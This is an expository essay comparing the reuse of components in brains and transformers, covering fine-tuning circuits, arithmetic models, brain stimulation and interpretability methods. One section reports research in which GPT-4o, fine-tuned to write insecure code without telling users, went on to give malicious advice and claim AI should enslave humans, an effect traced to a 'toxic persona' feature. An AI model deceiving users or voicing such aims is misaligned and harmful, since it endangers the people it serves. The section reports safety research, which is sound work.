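Engineers usually fine-tune a language model on far less data than they used to pretrain it, so adjusting existing circuits would be an efficient way for the model to learn. Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found evidence of this in a task that requires a model to track which object is in which box. They compared Llama-7B with several fine-tuned versions, including one whose training on arithmetic had also improved its performance on the box task. All the versions used largely the same circuit. Copying activations from a fine-tuned model into the original improved the original's performance, mostly through the parts of the circuit that handle information about position.

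However, Llama-7B could already do this task fairly well, so adjustment was the most likely outcome. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks that the models did badly before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the circuits had mostly the same components, but the connections between them had changed considerably. This is close to Anderson's account of how brains gain new abilities.

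Newer work compares whole models instead of one circuit at a time. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of two models at once to separate the features they share from those only one has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with the version fine-tuned for conversation. The standard way of training a crosscoder wrongly classified some shared features as unique to the chat version, so fine-tuning seemed to create more new features than it did. A better method still found features specific to the chat version, including some for false information and for refusing requests. Fine-tuning can therefore add features as well as adjust existing circuits.

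### From addition to subtraction

Researchers rarely know exactly which operations a circuit in a large language model performed before fine-tuning. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) avoided this problem in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* by training small transformers to add, working out how the models did it, and then training them to subtract.

In both addition and subtraction, a model has to find a preliminary answer digit for each pair of digits and determine whether to carry or borrow. It writes the answer from left to right, so it has to do this before it writes the digits further right.

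| | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary digit | Last digit of the sum | Difference, plus 10 if negative |
| Carry or borrow | The digits add up to 10 or more | The first digit is smaller |
| No carry or borrow | The digits add up to 8 or less | The first digit is larger |
| Depends on the digits to the right | The digits add up to 9 | The digits are equal |

If the answer to a subtraction is negative, as in 325 − 329, the model has to subtract the first number from the second and write a minus sign. A pair such as 3 and 7 therefore has three possible preliminary digits: 0 for addition, 6 for ordinary subtraction and 4 for reversed subtraction.

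Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of an accurate two-layer addition model into the first two layers of a larger model, usually one with three layers. They then trained the larger model on a mix of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. To see what happened to the inserted parts, they counted nodes (a node is an attention head or MLP at one position in the text). One model used 96 nodes, 48 of which came from the addition model.

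| Type of question | Inserted nodes used | Other nodes used |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 | 19 |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 | 30 |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 | 24 |

At least 34 of the 48 inserted nodes (42 + 40 − 48) must have served both addition and ordinary subtraction. Many heads that had produced only the addition digit now produced all three possible digits at once, and nodes that had detected carries now also detected borrows. Addition had also spread to 19 nodes outside the inserted circuit.

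The counts for subtraction may be too low. In a related test on a six-digit model, keeping only the nodes that ablation had identified reduced subtraction accuracy to half or less of its normal level. Ablation had missed about ten heads that could stand in for one another, so ablating any one of them had almost no effect. Restoring these heads brought accuracy back to at least 94% of normal.

The researchers looked for the directions in activation space that represented the borrow and the carry. The borrow direction was nearly the same in the two kinds of subtraction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The carry direction in addition was almost perpendicular to the borrow direction, with a similarity of about 0.21. The model could therefore keep carries and borrows apart even where they passed through the same components.

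The model also needs to choose which of the three digits to write. When the researchers replaced everything that the final step received on a subtraction problem with its values from an addition problem, the answer became the correct addition digit 96% of the time. No change along a single direction could do this, so the choice between operations depends on a pattern spread over many dimensions. (These results about directions come from one model trained once.)

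The inserted circuit had to change before it could serve both operations. In one six-digit model, the researchers reset the copied heads and MLPs to their original weights every 100 training steps. That model got 3,120 subtraction questions per million wrong, while models whose copied weights were allowed to change got at most 5 wrong. When they reset only the heads in another model, it got 8 wrong. This suggests that the MLPs needed to change most, but the evidence is weak because there was only one model with each kind of reset.

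Models that learned addition and subtraction together from the beginning also used the same nodes for both, so the order of learning matters less than this experiment might suggest. The similarity of the two operations is enough to explain the sharing, even if neither operation reused a circuit first learned for the other. Likewise, two skills can overlap in the brain because they need similar processing, even if neither reused tissue that first served the other.

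### Retained, displaced or forgotten

Most of these models remained good at addition. Of the twelve that started from an addition model and could adapt freely, ten got no more than 6 addition questions per million wrong. The worst, an 11-digit model, got 11,066 per million wrong, compared with 2 for a model that had learned only 11-digit addition. All twelve still trained on addition a fifth of the time, like the image networks that continued to train on objects.

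Without that practice, networks can forget very quickly. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that included the number one, such as 1 + 5, and then only on sums that included the number two. As the network learned the second set, it rapidly lost the ability to solve the first. They called this catastrophic interference, now usually called catastrophic forgetting. It happens because training changes whichever weights reduce the current error, including weights that an older skill depends on.

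A skill can also seem lost when it is only out of use. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small models whose original abilities they knew exactly. Fine-tuning rarely removed an ability and usually added a minimal transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of it. A little further training on a related task brought the ability back. A low score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the old circuit is gone. Measuring how quickly the model relearns the task is a better test.

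Rapid relearning is also ambiguous, because a model may rebuild a skill in a new place. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned language models to label names in text, then removed the half of each model's neurons most strongly associated with place names. They then retrained the models on the same task. The table gives results for one of these models, DistilBERT. The score combines the share of names found with the share of labels that were right.

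| Stage | Score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 |
| After pruning | 0.034 |
| Retrained for two passes through the data | 0.915 |
| Retrained for eight passes | 0.928 |

The model had represented place names mostly with neurons in later layers, but after retraining it used neurons in earlier layers. The neurons that took over had often responded to similar things before, and they then responded to both old and new concepts. This resembles neuronal recycling because a part's earlier function made it better suited to the new one. It also shows that retraining can make neurons more polysemantic.

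The experiment is weaker evidence about removing a particular concept. Pruning half the neurons lowered DistilBERT's score on place names by 95% and its score on all names by 96%, so the damage was not specific to places. In another model, DistilGPT2, removing the same number of neurons at random did more harm than removing the ones chosen for place names. Some of what the models relearned was probably the general ability to label names.

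Researchers have not run a comparable test on children's limb areas. Responses to limbs weakened there, but Nordt and colleagues left open whether this affects behaviour. If teenagers recognize hands as well as younger children do, hand recognition may have moved to other cortex, or the remaining limb-selective tissue may be enough. If it has moved, one place to look is the body-selective areas, which did not shrink significantly.

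## Side effects of intervening on shared parts

If a component serves several functions, changing it to alter one should disturb the others. A collateral effect is a change in a function that the intervention didn't target. Intervening on a shared component may produce no detectable collateral effect, either because other components compensate, as later layers of language models often do, or because the second function depends on the component too little. A collateral effect also doesn't prove that a component is shared, because the intervention may have changed something besides that component.

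### Pushing along one of two directions

Suppose that a network represents features A and B as directions of length 1, with an angle *θ* between them. It reads each feature by measuring how far the activations point along that feature's direction. To strengthen A, we add *s* units along A's direction. The readout of A rises by *s*, and the readout of B changes by

*s* × cos *θ*

| Angle between A and B | Change in A | Change in B |
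|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 0 |
| 60° | 4 | 2 |
| 30° | 4 | 3.5 |
| 120° | 4 | −2 |

We can avoid changing B by pushing perpendicular to it, but raising A by *s* then takes a longer push, of *s* / sin *θ*. At 60 degrees, raising A by 4 takes a push of 4.6 units, and at 10 degrees it takes 23. A push that long is more likely to disturb other features or put the network into a state it never normally enters.

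When features outnumber dimensions, there may be no direction that changes one feature's readout without changing others. If five features are arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, a push in any direction is perpendicular to at most one of them, so it changes at least four readouts.

### Fingers and numbers in the angular gyrus

In the 1920s the neurologist Josef Gerstmann described a few patients who had trouble calculating, writing, telling left from right and recognizing their own fingers. He thought that damage to the left parietal lobe had removed a single function that all four abilities depended on.

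The experiments described earlier, in which stimulating the left angular gyrus disturbed both finger and number tasks, gave this idea some support. Roux and colleagues used electrical current during surgery. In *Dexterity with numbers*, Rusconi, Walsh and Butterworth (2005) used magnetic pulses while volunteers did two finger tasks and two number tasks. In the finger tasks, volunteers felt a touch on one finger and pressed a key with that finger or its counterpart on the other hand. In the number tasks, they matched pairs of digits by size or by whether they were odd or even. The pulses affected finger awareness and judgements of number size in the same people. These adults no longer used their fingers for simple sums, so the pulses were probably not just interrupting finger counting.

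However, a standard magnetic coil stimulates about 1 to 2 square centimetres of cortex, according to Wagner and Rusconi's *Causal involvement of the left angular gyrus in higher functions* (2022). The angular gyrus contains at least two areas that differ in their cells and connections, so one pulse could easily disturb two separate circuits. Electrodes placed directly on the cortex are more precise. Morris and colleagues used them to reproduce all four of Gerstmann's symptoms in a patient with epilepsy by stimulating several adjacent sites, but no single site produced all four. Wagner and Rusconi conclude that such evidence counts against a shared piece of cortex.

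Rusconi, Pinel and colleagues (2009), in *A Disconnection Account of Gerstmann Syndrome*, had already proposed an alternative. They scanned five healthy people at high resolution, using a closely matched control task for each ability. For finger awareness, people looked at pictures of hands and reported when the ring finger was extended, and in the control task they reported when the palm was visible in the same pictures. Nobody had an area of left parietal cortex that was significantly active for all four abilities. But when the researchers traced the nerve fibres from the active areas, the fibres for all four abilities converged on a small region of white matter beneath the cortex. This region lay within the lesion of a patient with well-documented Gerstmann syndrome. Damage there could disconnect four separate circuits at once.

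This is a good explanation of why the four symptoms occur together after a lesion. It is weaker evidence about whether fingers and numbers share cortex, because two of the abilities can do so even if all four do not. The study included only five people, so it could also have missed a weak overlap.

In *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability*, Penner-Wilger and Anderson (2013) argue that fingers and numbers share a circuit, using evidence that doesn't depend on stimulation. If the two merely used neighbouring tissue, mathematical ability should be just as closely related to writing and telling left from right, which also use tissue nearby. In children, finger awareness predicts mathematical ability, but these other abilities are related to it only weakly or not at all. This is evidence against proximity as the explanation, although two abilities can be correlated without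 sharing a circuit.

Penner-Wilger and Anderson also predict that finger and number tasks will interfere with each other, and cite an experiment that found such an effect. People saw the number 1, 2, 4 or 5 just before a mild electric shock to the thumb or little finger of the right hand, and pressed a pedal when they felt the shock. With the palm down, people responded more slowly to thumb shocks and faster to little finger shocks after larger numbers. With the palm up, the pattern reversed. Stray current in the brain can't explain this, because nobody stimulated the brain. But turning the hand over swaps the positions of the thumb and little finger, so the numbers may have interacted with left and right rather than with particular fingers.

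### Mood and impulse control after deep brain stimulation

Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease by placing electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. Regular electrical pulses from the electrodes can relieve tremor, stiffness and slowness, but they can also make patients elated, agitated or impulsive. Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, report elevated mood in roughly 4% to 15% of patients.

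Comparing patients before and after surgery is a poor way to study these effects because doctors usually reduce patients' dopamine medication once the electrodes are working. *Psychiatric Outcomes of Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pomes, D'Urso and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 studies. In one group of patients, apathy rose from 3% before surgery to 25% about six years later, but the reduction in medication may have contributed. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that most before-and-after studies find fewer impulse-control disorders after surgery, but lower doses of medication could account for this improvement. Comparisons with the stimulator on and off avoid this problem, but their results are mixed.

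Coutinho and colleagues filmed a 73-year-old patient while changing his stimulation settings within a single session, and measured his mood on a scale where lower scores are more positive. He scored 51 at his usual settings and 43 after they increased the current on the right. When they switched on an additional, lower contact on the left, his score fell to −4. He felt ecstatic, paced around the room and grabbed an examiner's leg. When they restored his usual settings, he became calm again and scored 46. This is strong evidence that the stimulation caused the change, but it doesn't show which tissue was responsible.

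The usual explanation is that current reaches the wrong part of the nucleus. The upper outer part is mainly connected to circuits for movement, and the lower inner part to circuits for emotion. *Anatomical Correlates of Uncontrollable Laughter With Unilateral Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* attributes emotional side effects partly to the nucleus's small size. Coutinho and colleagues' model of the current fits this explanation, since the additional contact stimulated more of the lower inner part. But the model showed a similar spread on the right, where stimulation had little effect on mood. The right electrode used a different pattern of pulses, so the two sides are not directly comparable.

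A larger study found less separation between movement and mood. Gourisankar, Eisenstein and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping movement, mood, motivation and mentation in the subthalamic nucleus*, tested 74 patients using one contact near the top of the nucleus and another near the bottom. They chose the contacts from brain scans, without considering how well each one worked, and neither the patients nor the raters knew which was on. Both contacts improved movement, by an average of 4.2 points, and reduced anxiety, by 6.2 points for the upper contact and 9.5 for the lower one. The difference in anxiety was no longer significant when the researchers left out patients who could not tolerate the standard voltage. The sites that improved movement overlapped substantially with those that improved mood.

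This could mean that the same cells serve both functions, or that current from one contact reached two sets of cells. Patients may also have felt less anxious because they could move more easily, in which case the two functions would not need to share any part of the nucleus.

In healthy animals, the effects of stimulation cannot come from relief of Parkinson's disease. Bertrand, Chabardes and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of the subthalamic nucleus to motor, cognitive and limbic processes*, trained two monkeys to touch a blue square, or to touch the opposite side of the screen when they saw an orange star. The electrode in each monkey had four contacts about half a millimetre apart. High-frequency stimulation made the simple response to the square faster only at the upper outer contact, by about 38 milliseconds in one monkey and 60 in the other. It changed performance on the harder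 task only at the lower inner contact. But low-frequency stimulation made the simple response faster at almost every contact, so how separate the functions appeared depended on pulse frequency as well as electrode position.

### Editing a word with two meanings

In a neural network, researchers can change only the neurons they choose, with no current spreading to neighbours. Ait Hou and Hwa used this precision in their study of ambiguous words such as "bank". They called a neuron sense-selective if its average activations for the two meanings differed by more than two standard deviations, and sense-blind if it was active for the word but the averages differed by less than half a standard deviation.

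They then ablated equal numbers of each kind in GPT-2, along with randomly chosen neurons for comparison. The table shows the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, averaged over 53 words. A positive number means predictions got worse.

| Neurons ablated | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
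| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating neurons selective for one meaning mostly affected that meaning. The result for B is convincing, but the change for A was no larger than the change from ablating random neurons, which went in the opposite direction.

On average, removing the sense-blind neurons did little harm to either meaning, even though they respond to both. One likely reason is that many other neurons also carry information about which word is present. A simple classifier could detect the word about 85% of the time from any of the groups of neurons, including the random one.

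Editing gave a clearer sign that a word's meanings share parts of the model. Ait Hou and Hwa used ROME, which changes a model's stored associations by adjusting the weights of an MLP, to alter the model's prediction for one meaning of a word. They then measured the damage to its prediction for the other meaning.

| Neurons available for editing | Selectivity of the edit |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective only | 0.540 |
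| All (standard ROME) | 0.519 |
| Sense-blind only | 0.512 |

As the prediction implies, edits to sense-blind neurons were the least selective. Restricting edits to sense-selective neurons was significantly better than standard ROME, but only by about 4%. Unlike the neuron that responds to lipstick and wild boar, sense-blind neurons respond consistently to one word, which the model uses for two meanings. An edit can therefore have side effects even when a neuron's responses have an obvious common cause.

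### Steering and its cost to other abilities

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. The direction often comes from a sparse autoencoder.

O'Brien and colleagues amplified features associated with refusing requests in a small model, Phi-3 Mini, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The model became better at resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers, but its scores fell on general benchmarks, including on harmless questions unrelated to refusal.

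Scores may fall because refusal features also contribute to general ability, or because their directions overlap with those of other features. But a strong enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. To check, researchers can push equally far along unrelated features. If scores fall just as much, the strength of the push is probably the cause. If they fall much less, the damage has more to do with the refusal features themselves.

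### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Fine-tuning can have wider effects than steering because it changes the weights, which the model uses for every input. Consider a single output that multiplies a list of features *x* by a list of weights *w* and adds up the results. A training step on *x* changes the weights in proportion to *x* and the error *e*. The output for a different input *x′* then changes by

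*η* × *e* × (*x* · *x′*)

where *η* is the size of the step and *x* · *x′* measures how much the two inputs' features overlap. With no overlap, the second output stays the same. With some overlap, part of what the model learns about one input carries over to the other. This is useful when we want the model to generalize and a collateral effect when we don't.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

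In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on these examples did not produce the broader change, although the assistant's code was the same, so insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on the assistant deceiving the user, as it did in the first set of examples.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning to shared features. It used a sparse autoencoder to compare models before and after fine-tuning, and found that training on bad advice or insecure code increased the activity of a "toxic persona" feature. This feature was also active in text about morally questionable characters. Amplifying it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in misaligned models reduced them. Fine-tuning misaligned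 models on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored normal behaviour. The steering results are stronger evidence of a shared cause than a correlation would be, but other features also contributed.

### Telling a shared part from a badly aimed intervention

In brains, the most direct test is to move the electrode slightly or reduce the current. If a side effect disappears while the intended effect remains, the current was probably reaching a neighbouring circuit. If both effects weaken together wherever the electrode goes, it is more plausible that they share a circuit. The test isn't conclusive, because two functions of one circuit can need different amounts of disturbance to change noticeably. For example, mood might change only at a high current even if the same cells control movement.

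Moving the electrode can also show how spatially precise an effect is. In *It is not just the category*, Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022) found that stimulating a patch of monkey cortex that responds most strongly to bodies also changed decisions about faces and houses. In the one monkey they tested at different positions, moving the electrode by millimetres changed the effect. The effect also depended on where the possible answers appeared on the screen, so the current may have affected how the monkeys chose as well as what they saw.

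Other controls check whether an effect is specific to a place or a task. Researchers who use magnetic pulses often also stimulate the top of the head, where the clicks and sensations may be distracting too. They also add a task that should not need the target region. In a study that Wagner and Rusconi review, pulses over the left angular gyrus made people describe past and imagined events in less detail than pulses over the top of the head did. People could still list as many words related to a cue, so the pulses had not simply made it harder to speak or concentrate.

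Researchers apply the same logic to neural networks. As controls, they ablate random components, replace activations with values from another normal prompt, and test unrelated abilities.

Researchers can also run a test on networks that is not yet practical in human brains. Suppose changing a head to affect task A also disturbs task B. Researchers can send the head's changed output only to the later components that serve A, and give all other components its original output. If B recovers, it depended on the head's output through a separate route. If B is still disturbed, it probably depends on something that A's components produce, much as a patient's mood may depend on being able to move.

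### Choosing directions instead of neurons

Working with directions helps most when features are separate but don't line up with individual neurons. In the earlier rotation example, two neurons represent features A and B in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Suppose A has a value of 2, B has a value of 1, and we want to remove A.

| Intervention | A | B |
|---|---|---|
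| None | 2 | 1 |
| Silence the first neuron | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Silence the second neuron | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Remove A's direction | 0 | 1 |

Silencing either neuron changes both features and fails to remove A. Removing A's direction eliminates A and leaves B unchanged. If the directions were 60 degrees apart instead, removing A's direction would also change B's readout, by half as much as A's.

The choice of direction also has to be accurate. Ait Hou and Hwa looked for directions that distinguish a word from its synonyms, and so represent the word itself instead of its meaning. A shared word made activations more similar than a shared meaning did. Removing 20 of these directions reduced that difference by 37% to 51%, and removing 50 reversed it, so a small set of directions accounted for the effect of sharing a word. But this result only concerns the similarity of activations, and doesn't guarantee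 that a model's other abilities will survive the removal.

Even a perfectly accurate direction can't separate two functions that use the same feature. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses the same features for a sum written in digits and for one implied by a journal's volume number. Suppressing one of these features to change the first kind of answer would probably affect the second too, even if the feature's direction were perpendicular to every other feature's. To change only one, researchers would have to intervene downstream, on the connections that carry the feature to that task.

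## Where the comparison between cortex and transformers breaks down

A cortical region that contributes to both finger awareness and arithmetic differs from an artificial neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boar, despite their apparent resemblance. The region contains millions of neurons, its two uses have a plausible connection, and nobody can record or change all of it. Such differences undermine some conclusions people draw about transformers from brains, though defenders of the comparison can answer several of the objections.

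### Millions of neurons against one

According to *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, an fMRI voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contains about 16,000 to 24,000 neurons. The table applies that density to the larger volumes in the studies described earlier, assuming the cortex is 2.5 millimetres thick.

| Tissue | Neurons (rough estimate) |
|---|---|
| Voxel 2 mm across | 130,000 |
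| Voxel 3 mm across | 430,000 |
| Voxel in Haxby's 2001 study (3.5 mm) | 690,000 |
| One of Anderson's small regions (1.5 cm²) | 6 million |

(Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* gives a looser figure of a million or so brain cells per voxel. The two are compatible, because there are about two supporting cells for every neuron.)

A region with many uses may consist entirely of neurons with one use each. *Understanding multivariate brain activity* models a voxel's response as a weighted sum of 180 neurons, each tuned to lines at a particular angle. The voxel responds to lines at every angle, although each neuron responds mainly to one. Anderson's evidence is about regions, so it doesn't show that single neurons mix functions and can't serve as a precedent for polysemantic neurons.

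The mismatch also rules out the localists' best reply, which is to look for smaller specialized areas inside a region, as they did with Broca's area. An artificial neuron can't be divided into smaller parts, so researchers have to look at the simultaneous activity of other neurons to tell whether it is responding to lipstick or wild boar.

The obvious remedy is to compare artificial neurons with biological neurons. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, treat polysemanticity and mixed selectivity as similar notions. Some biological neurons do have several uses, such as the cells in MT that are selective for both motion and depth.

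Biological neurons are much more complicated than artificial ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite an estimate that simulating one biological neuron can take 1,000 artificial neurons. At that rate, the 9,216 neurons in an MLP block of Gemma 2 2B would be equivalent to about nine biological neurons, and one artificial neuron would correspond to a small piece of a cell.

Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, doubt that most of this extra detail affects which algorithms a brain uses. They point to successful models of dopamine neurons and of cells that track the direction an animal is facing, all of which leave out dendrites, ion channels and the timing of individual spikes. If Whittington and Dorrell are right, it is reasonable to compare what biological and artificial neurons respond to, even though the neurons themselves are very different.

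### The counterpart of a region

A transformer layer is like a cortical region in that it contains thousands of neurons. But every token passes through every layer, so we should expect each layer to be active in many tasks.

An attention head is a better match for a cortical region in one respect, because a task may or may not depend on it. Some heads also perform a recognizable operation in several tasks. But a head mainly moves information between positions in the text, while a cortical region receives signals, transforms them and sends them on.

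A set of directions can match a function more closely than a layer or a head does. But several sets can share neurons, so a set has no location of its own. Researchers also look for directions that each have one meaning, so it is odd to ask whether one of them has many uses.

The choice of unit affects how much sharing there seems to be. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap between circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, but circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks. A transformer can therefore look more or less like the cortex Anderson describes, depending on the unit we choose.

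*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating the choice of which part to study as a hypothesis. If a neuron seems to explain a behaviour, researchers should check whether the rest of the population can support that behaviour without it. If a pattern across many neurons seems to explain it, they should check whether a few neurons would be enough. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers could still read task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that were selective for them, which a study of only the selective neurons would have missed.

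### Related and unrelated uses

Anderson expects a circuit to gain a new use when its structure suits that use. So if a brain region serves two tasks, it is reasonable to look for a single operation that both rely on, such as the storage array proposed for fingers and numbers. By contrast, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes individual neurons in artificial networks as often encoding unrelated concepts.

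If superposition is the cause, the concepts needn't have anything in common, as long as they rarely appear together. Lipstick and wild boar meet that condition, and a search for an operation that both require would probably fail. The neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies its nonlinear function in both cases, but every other neuron in its layer does the same, so this arithmetic doesn't explain why these two features share a neuron.

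The things a network component responds to aren't always unrelated, though. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a failure of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers had found neurons in the model that were sensitive to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain. A picture of a phone and the word "phone" are obviously connected, and knowing this helps predict what the model will do.

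The cortical examples may also look more coherent than they are, because researchers usually find that two tasks use the same region before they judge whether the tasks are related. A description as broad as "sensorimotor integration" would cover almost any two tasks.

The contrast is partly due to comparing brain regions with individual artificial neurons. Mover heads, which are larger components than neurons, have related uses in several tasks, while some prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of a picture and a rule that an experimenter paired arbitrarily. The safest conclusion is that two unrelated responses in an artificial neuron are not evidence of a shared underlying operation, whatever is true of cortical regions.

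### Describing the same activity in other terms

Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of features rather than the responses of neurons, because a rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic.

Liu and colleagues show that comparing two systems by their neuron activations can be misleading. In simulations, two systems that shared only some of their features could look more similar than two with identical features, because the second pair had packed its features into fewer neurons. When the researchers trained sparse autoencoders to recover the features, systems with identical features matched nearly perfectly, as long as they had enough neurons for recovery to be possible. In pretrained image models, recovered features also matched better than raw activations did.

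A network may seem to reuse most of its neurons, yet have mostly single-purpose parts when researchers describe it by directions in activation space. It is therefore risky to treat polysemantic neurons as proof that a network reuses its parts in Anderson's sense.

Neuroscientists can redescribe brain activity too. A review by He and colleagues covers methods that summarize the activity of many neurons with a few underlying factors. These methods usually assume fewer factors than neurons, while sparse autoencoders look for more features than neurons. Neuroscientists could drop that assumption, but the greater obstacle is that they record only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. Interpretability researchers can describe a whole layer in new terms, put the reconstructed activations back into the model, and see whether the rest of the model still works, which nobody can do with a recorded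 brain.

There may be more than one good redescription, even if each can be tested. Hu and colleagues note that separately trained autoencoders can find different individual features, even when the features cover the same part of activation space. Shi and colleagues describe a more worrying result, in which autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A redescription can therefore do well on those evaluations without identifying the parts that the network uses.

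### Why single neurons may matter more in brains

Whittington and Dorrell argue that there is more reason to treat real neurons as natural units than those in an ordinary artificial network, because firing uses energy and a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. For example, suppose that two neurons have to carry two variables, each ranging from −1 to 1 and averaging zero. Each neuron then needs a constant added to its rate to keep it from falling below zero.

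If each neuron carries one variable, that constant is 1. Rotating this code by 45 degrees makes one neuron carry 0.71 times the sum of the variables and the other 0.71 times their difference. If the variables can take any combination of values, each mixture can fall to −1.41, so the constant has to be 1.41. The table gives the average firing of the two neurons combined.

| | One variable per neuron | Both variables in each neuron |
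|---|---|---|
| Any combination of values can occur | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| The sizes of the two values never add up to more than 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

In the first case, a brain saves energy by giving each variable its own neuron. In the second, extreme values never coincide, so mixing variables in one neuron uses less energy. Whittington and Dorrell similarly report that these constraints separate variables only when the inputs cover enough of the possible combinations.

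The usual penalty on weights in network training does not favour concentrating weight in fewer connections, because it depends on the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 3 and 4 have squares that add up to 25, as do weights of 5 and 0, so rotating one pair into the other leaves the penalty unchanged. A penalty on the sum of absolute values would favour the second pair, since 5 is less than 7. However, nonlinear functions such as ReLU do distinguish individual neurons.

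Interpretability researchers' reasons for studying directions instead of neurons may therefore not apply to brains. Whittington and Dorrell give the example of place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place, and grid cells, which fire at many places in a regular pattern. The two types look very similar when researchers reduce each population's activity to its main dimensions, but the responses of single cells helped researchers work out that they serve different purposes.

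Whittington and Dorrell concede that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and they say much more work is needed on vision, where researchers often don't know which algorithm the brain uses. The many mixed neurons in prefrontal cortex are also hard to explain with a simple version of their view, though the second row of the table gives a possible explanation for some of them.

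### Place, time and history

Neighbouring neurons in the cortex often have similar tuning, which Whittington and Dorrell attribute partly to pressure to keep connections short. When researchers penalise long connections in artificial networks, the units form maps like those in the visual cortex. The order of neurons within a transformer layer is arbitrary, so Anderson's argument from the scatter of language regions has no counterpart in transformers, except perhaps in the distance between layers.

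Brain components can also change their function over time. Face neurons switch codes within a fraction of a second, and chemicals called neuromodulators can make the same circuit do different things. A transformer's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so a neuron that receives the same inputs always has the same activation. A component's role can still vary with its input, as it did for the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium. But a change in tuning between pictures can't explain why an artificial neuron responds to both lipstick and wild boar.

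Cortex and transformers also recover from disruption differently. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment on mice that had to hold a planned movement in mind. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one hemisphere, its activity returned to the right pattern soon afterward, but after they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. The intact side had evidently been restoring the other. Later layers of a transformer can compensate for an ablated head, but they can't send a signal back to restore it while computing the same token.

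Hu and colleagues compare compensation in transformers with experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song immediately, but a permanent lesion there causes only a temporary deficit. This suggests that an ablation can disturb parts that would otherwise work normally. However, the bird recovers over time, whereas a transformer compensates within a single prediction. Ablating a head and then training the model further would be a closer counterpart to the lesion.

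The two systems also have different histories. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes evolution as a kind of pretraining that gives animals some abilities from birth, such as detecting threats. When a new ability uses the same brain region as an old one, the region's earlier function may explain why. A transformer starts from random weights and learns many abilities together, so two features can share a neuron even if neither used it first. Fine-tuning does introduce a definite order, but *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) warns that the lack of evolutionary constraints may limit what AI models can explain about brains.

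The learning rule may affect how much components are shared across functions. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce one overall error. He et al. suggest that if learning in brains is more local, it may produce more modular structures, which would make it easier to assign functions to parts of a brain than to parts of a network. Heavy sharing in a transformer could then result from how it learned, and we could infer little about the cortex from it.

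### What full access changes

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah lists reasons studying a network is easier than studying a brain. Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and return to the same unchanged neurons. They know the strength of every connection and can edit any of them. They can also share the model, so other teams can study the same neuron that one team has identified as a car detector.

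Some of neuroscience's disputes about reuse depended on the limits of brain measurement. Researchers studying a single language model don't need to average over different brains or set a threshold to separate activity from noise, so they face no direct counterpart to the debate over whether averaging made Broca's area look more general than it is.

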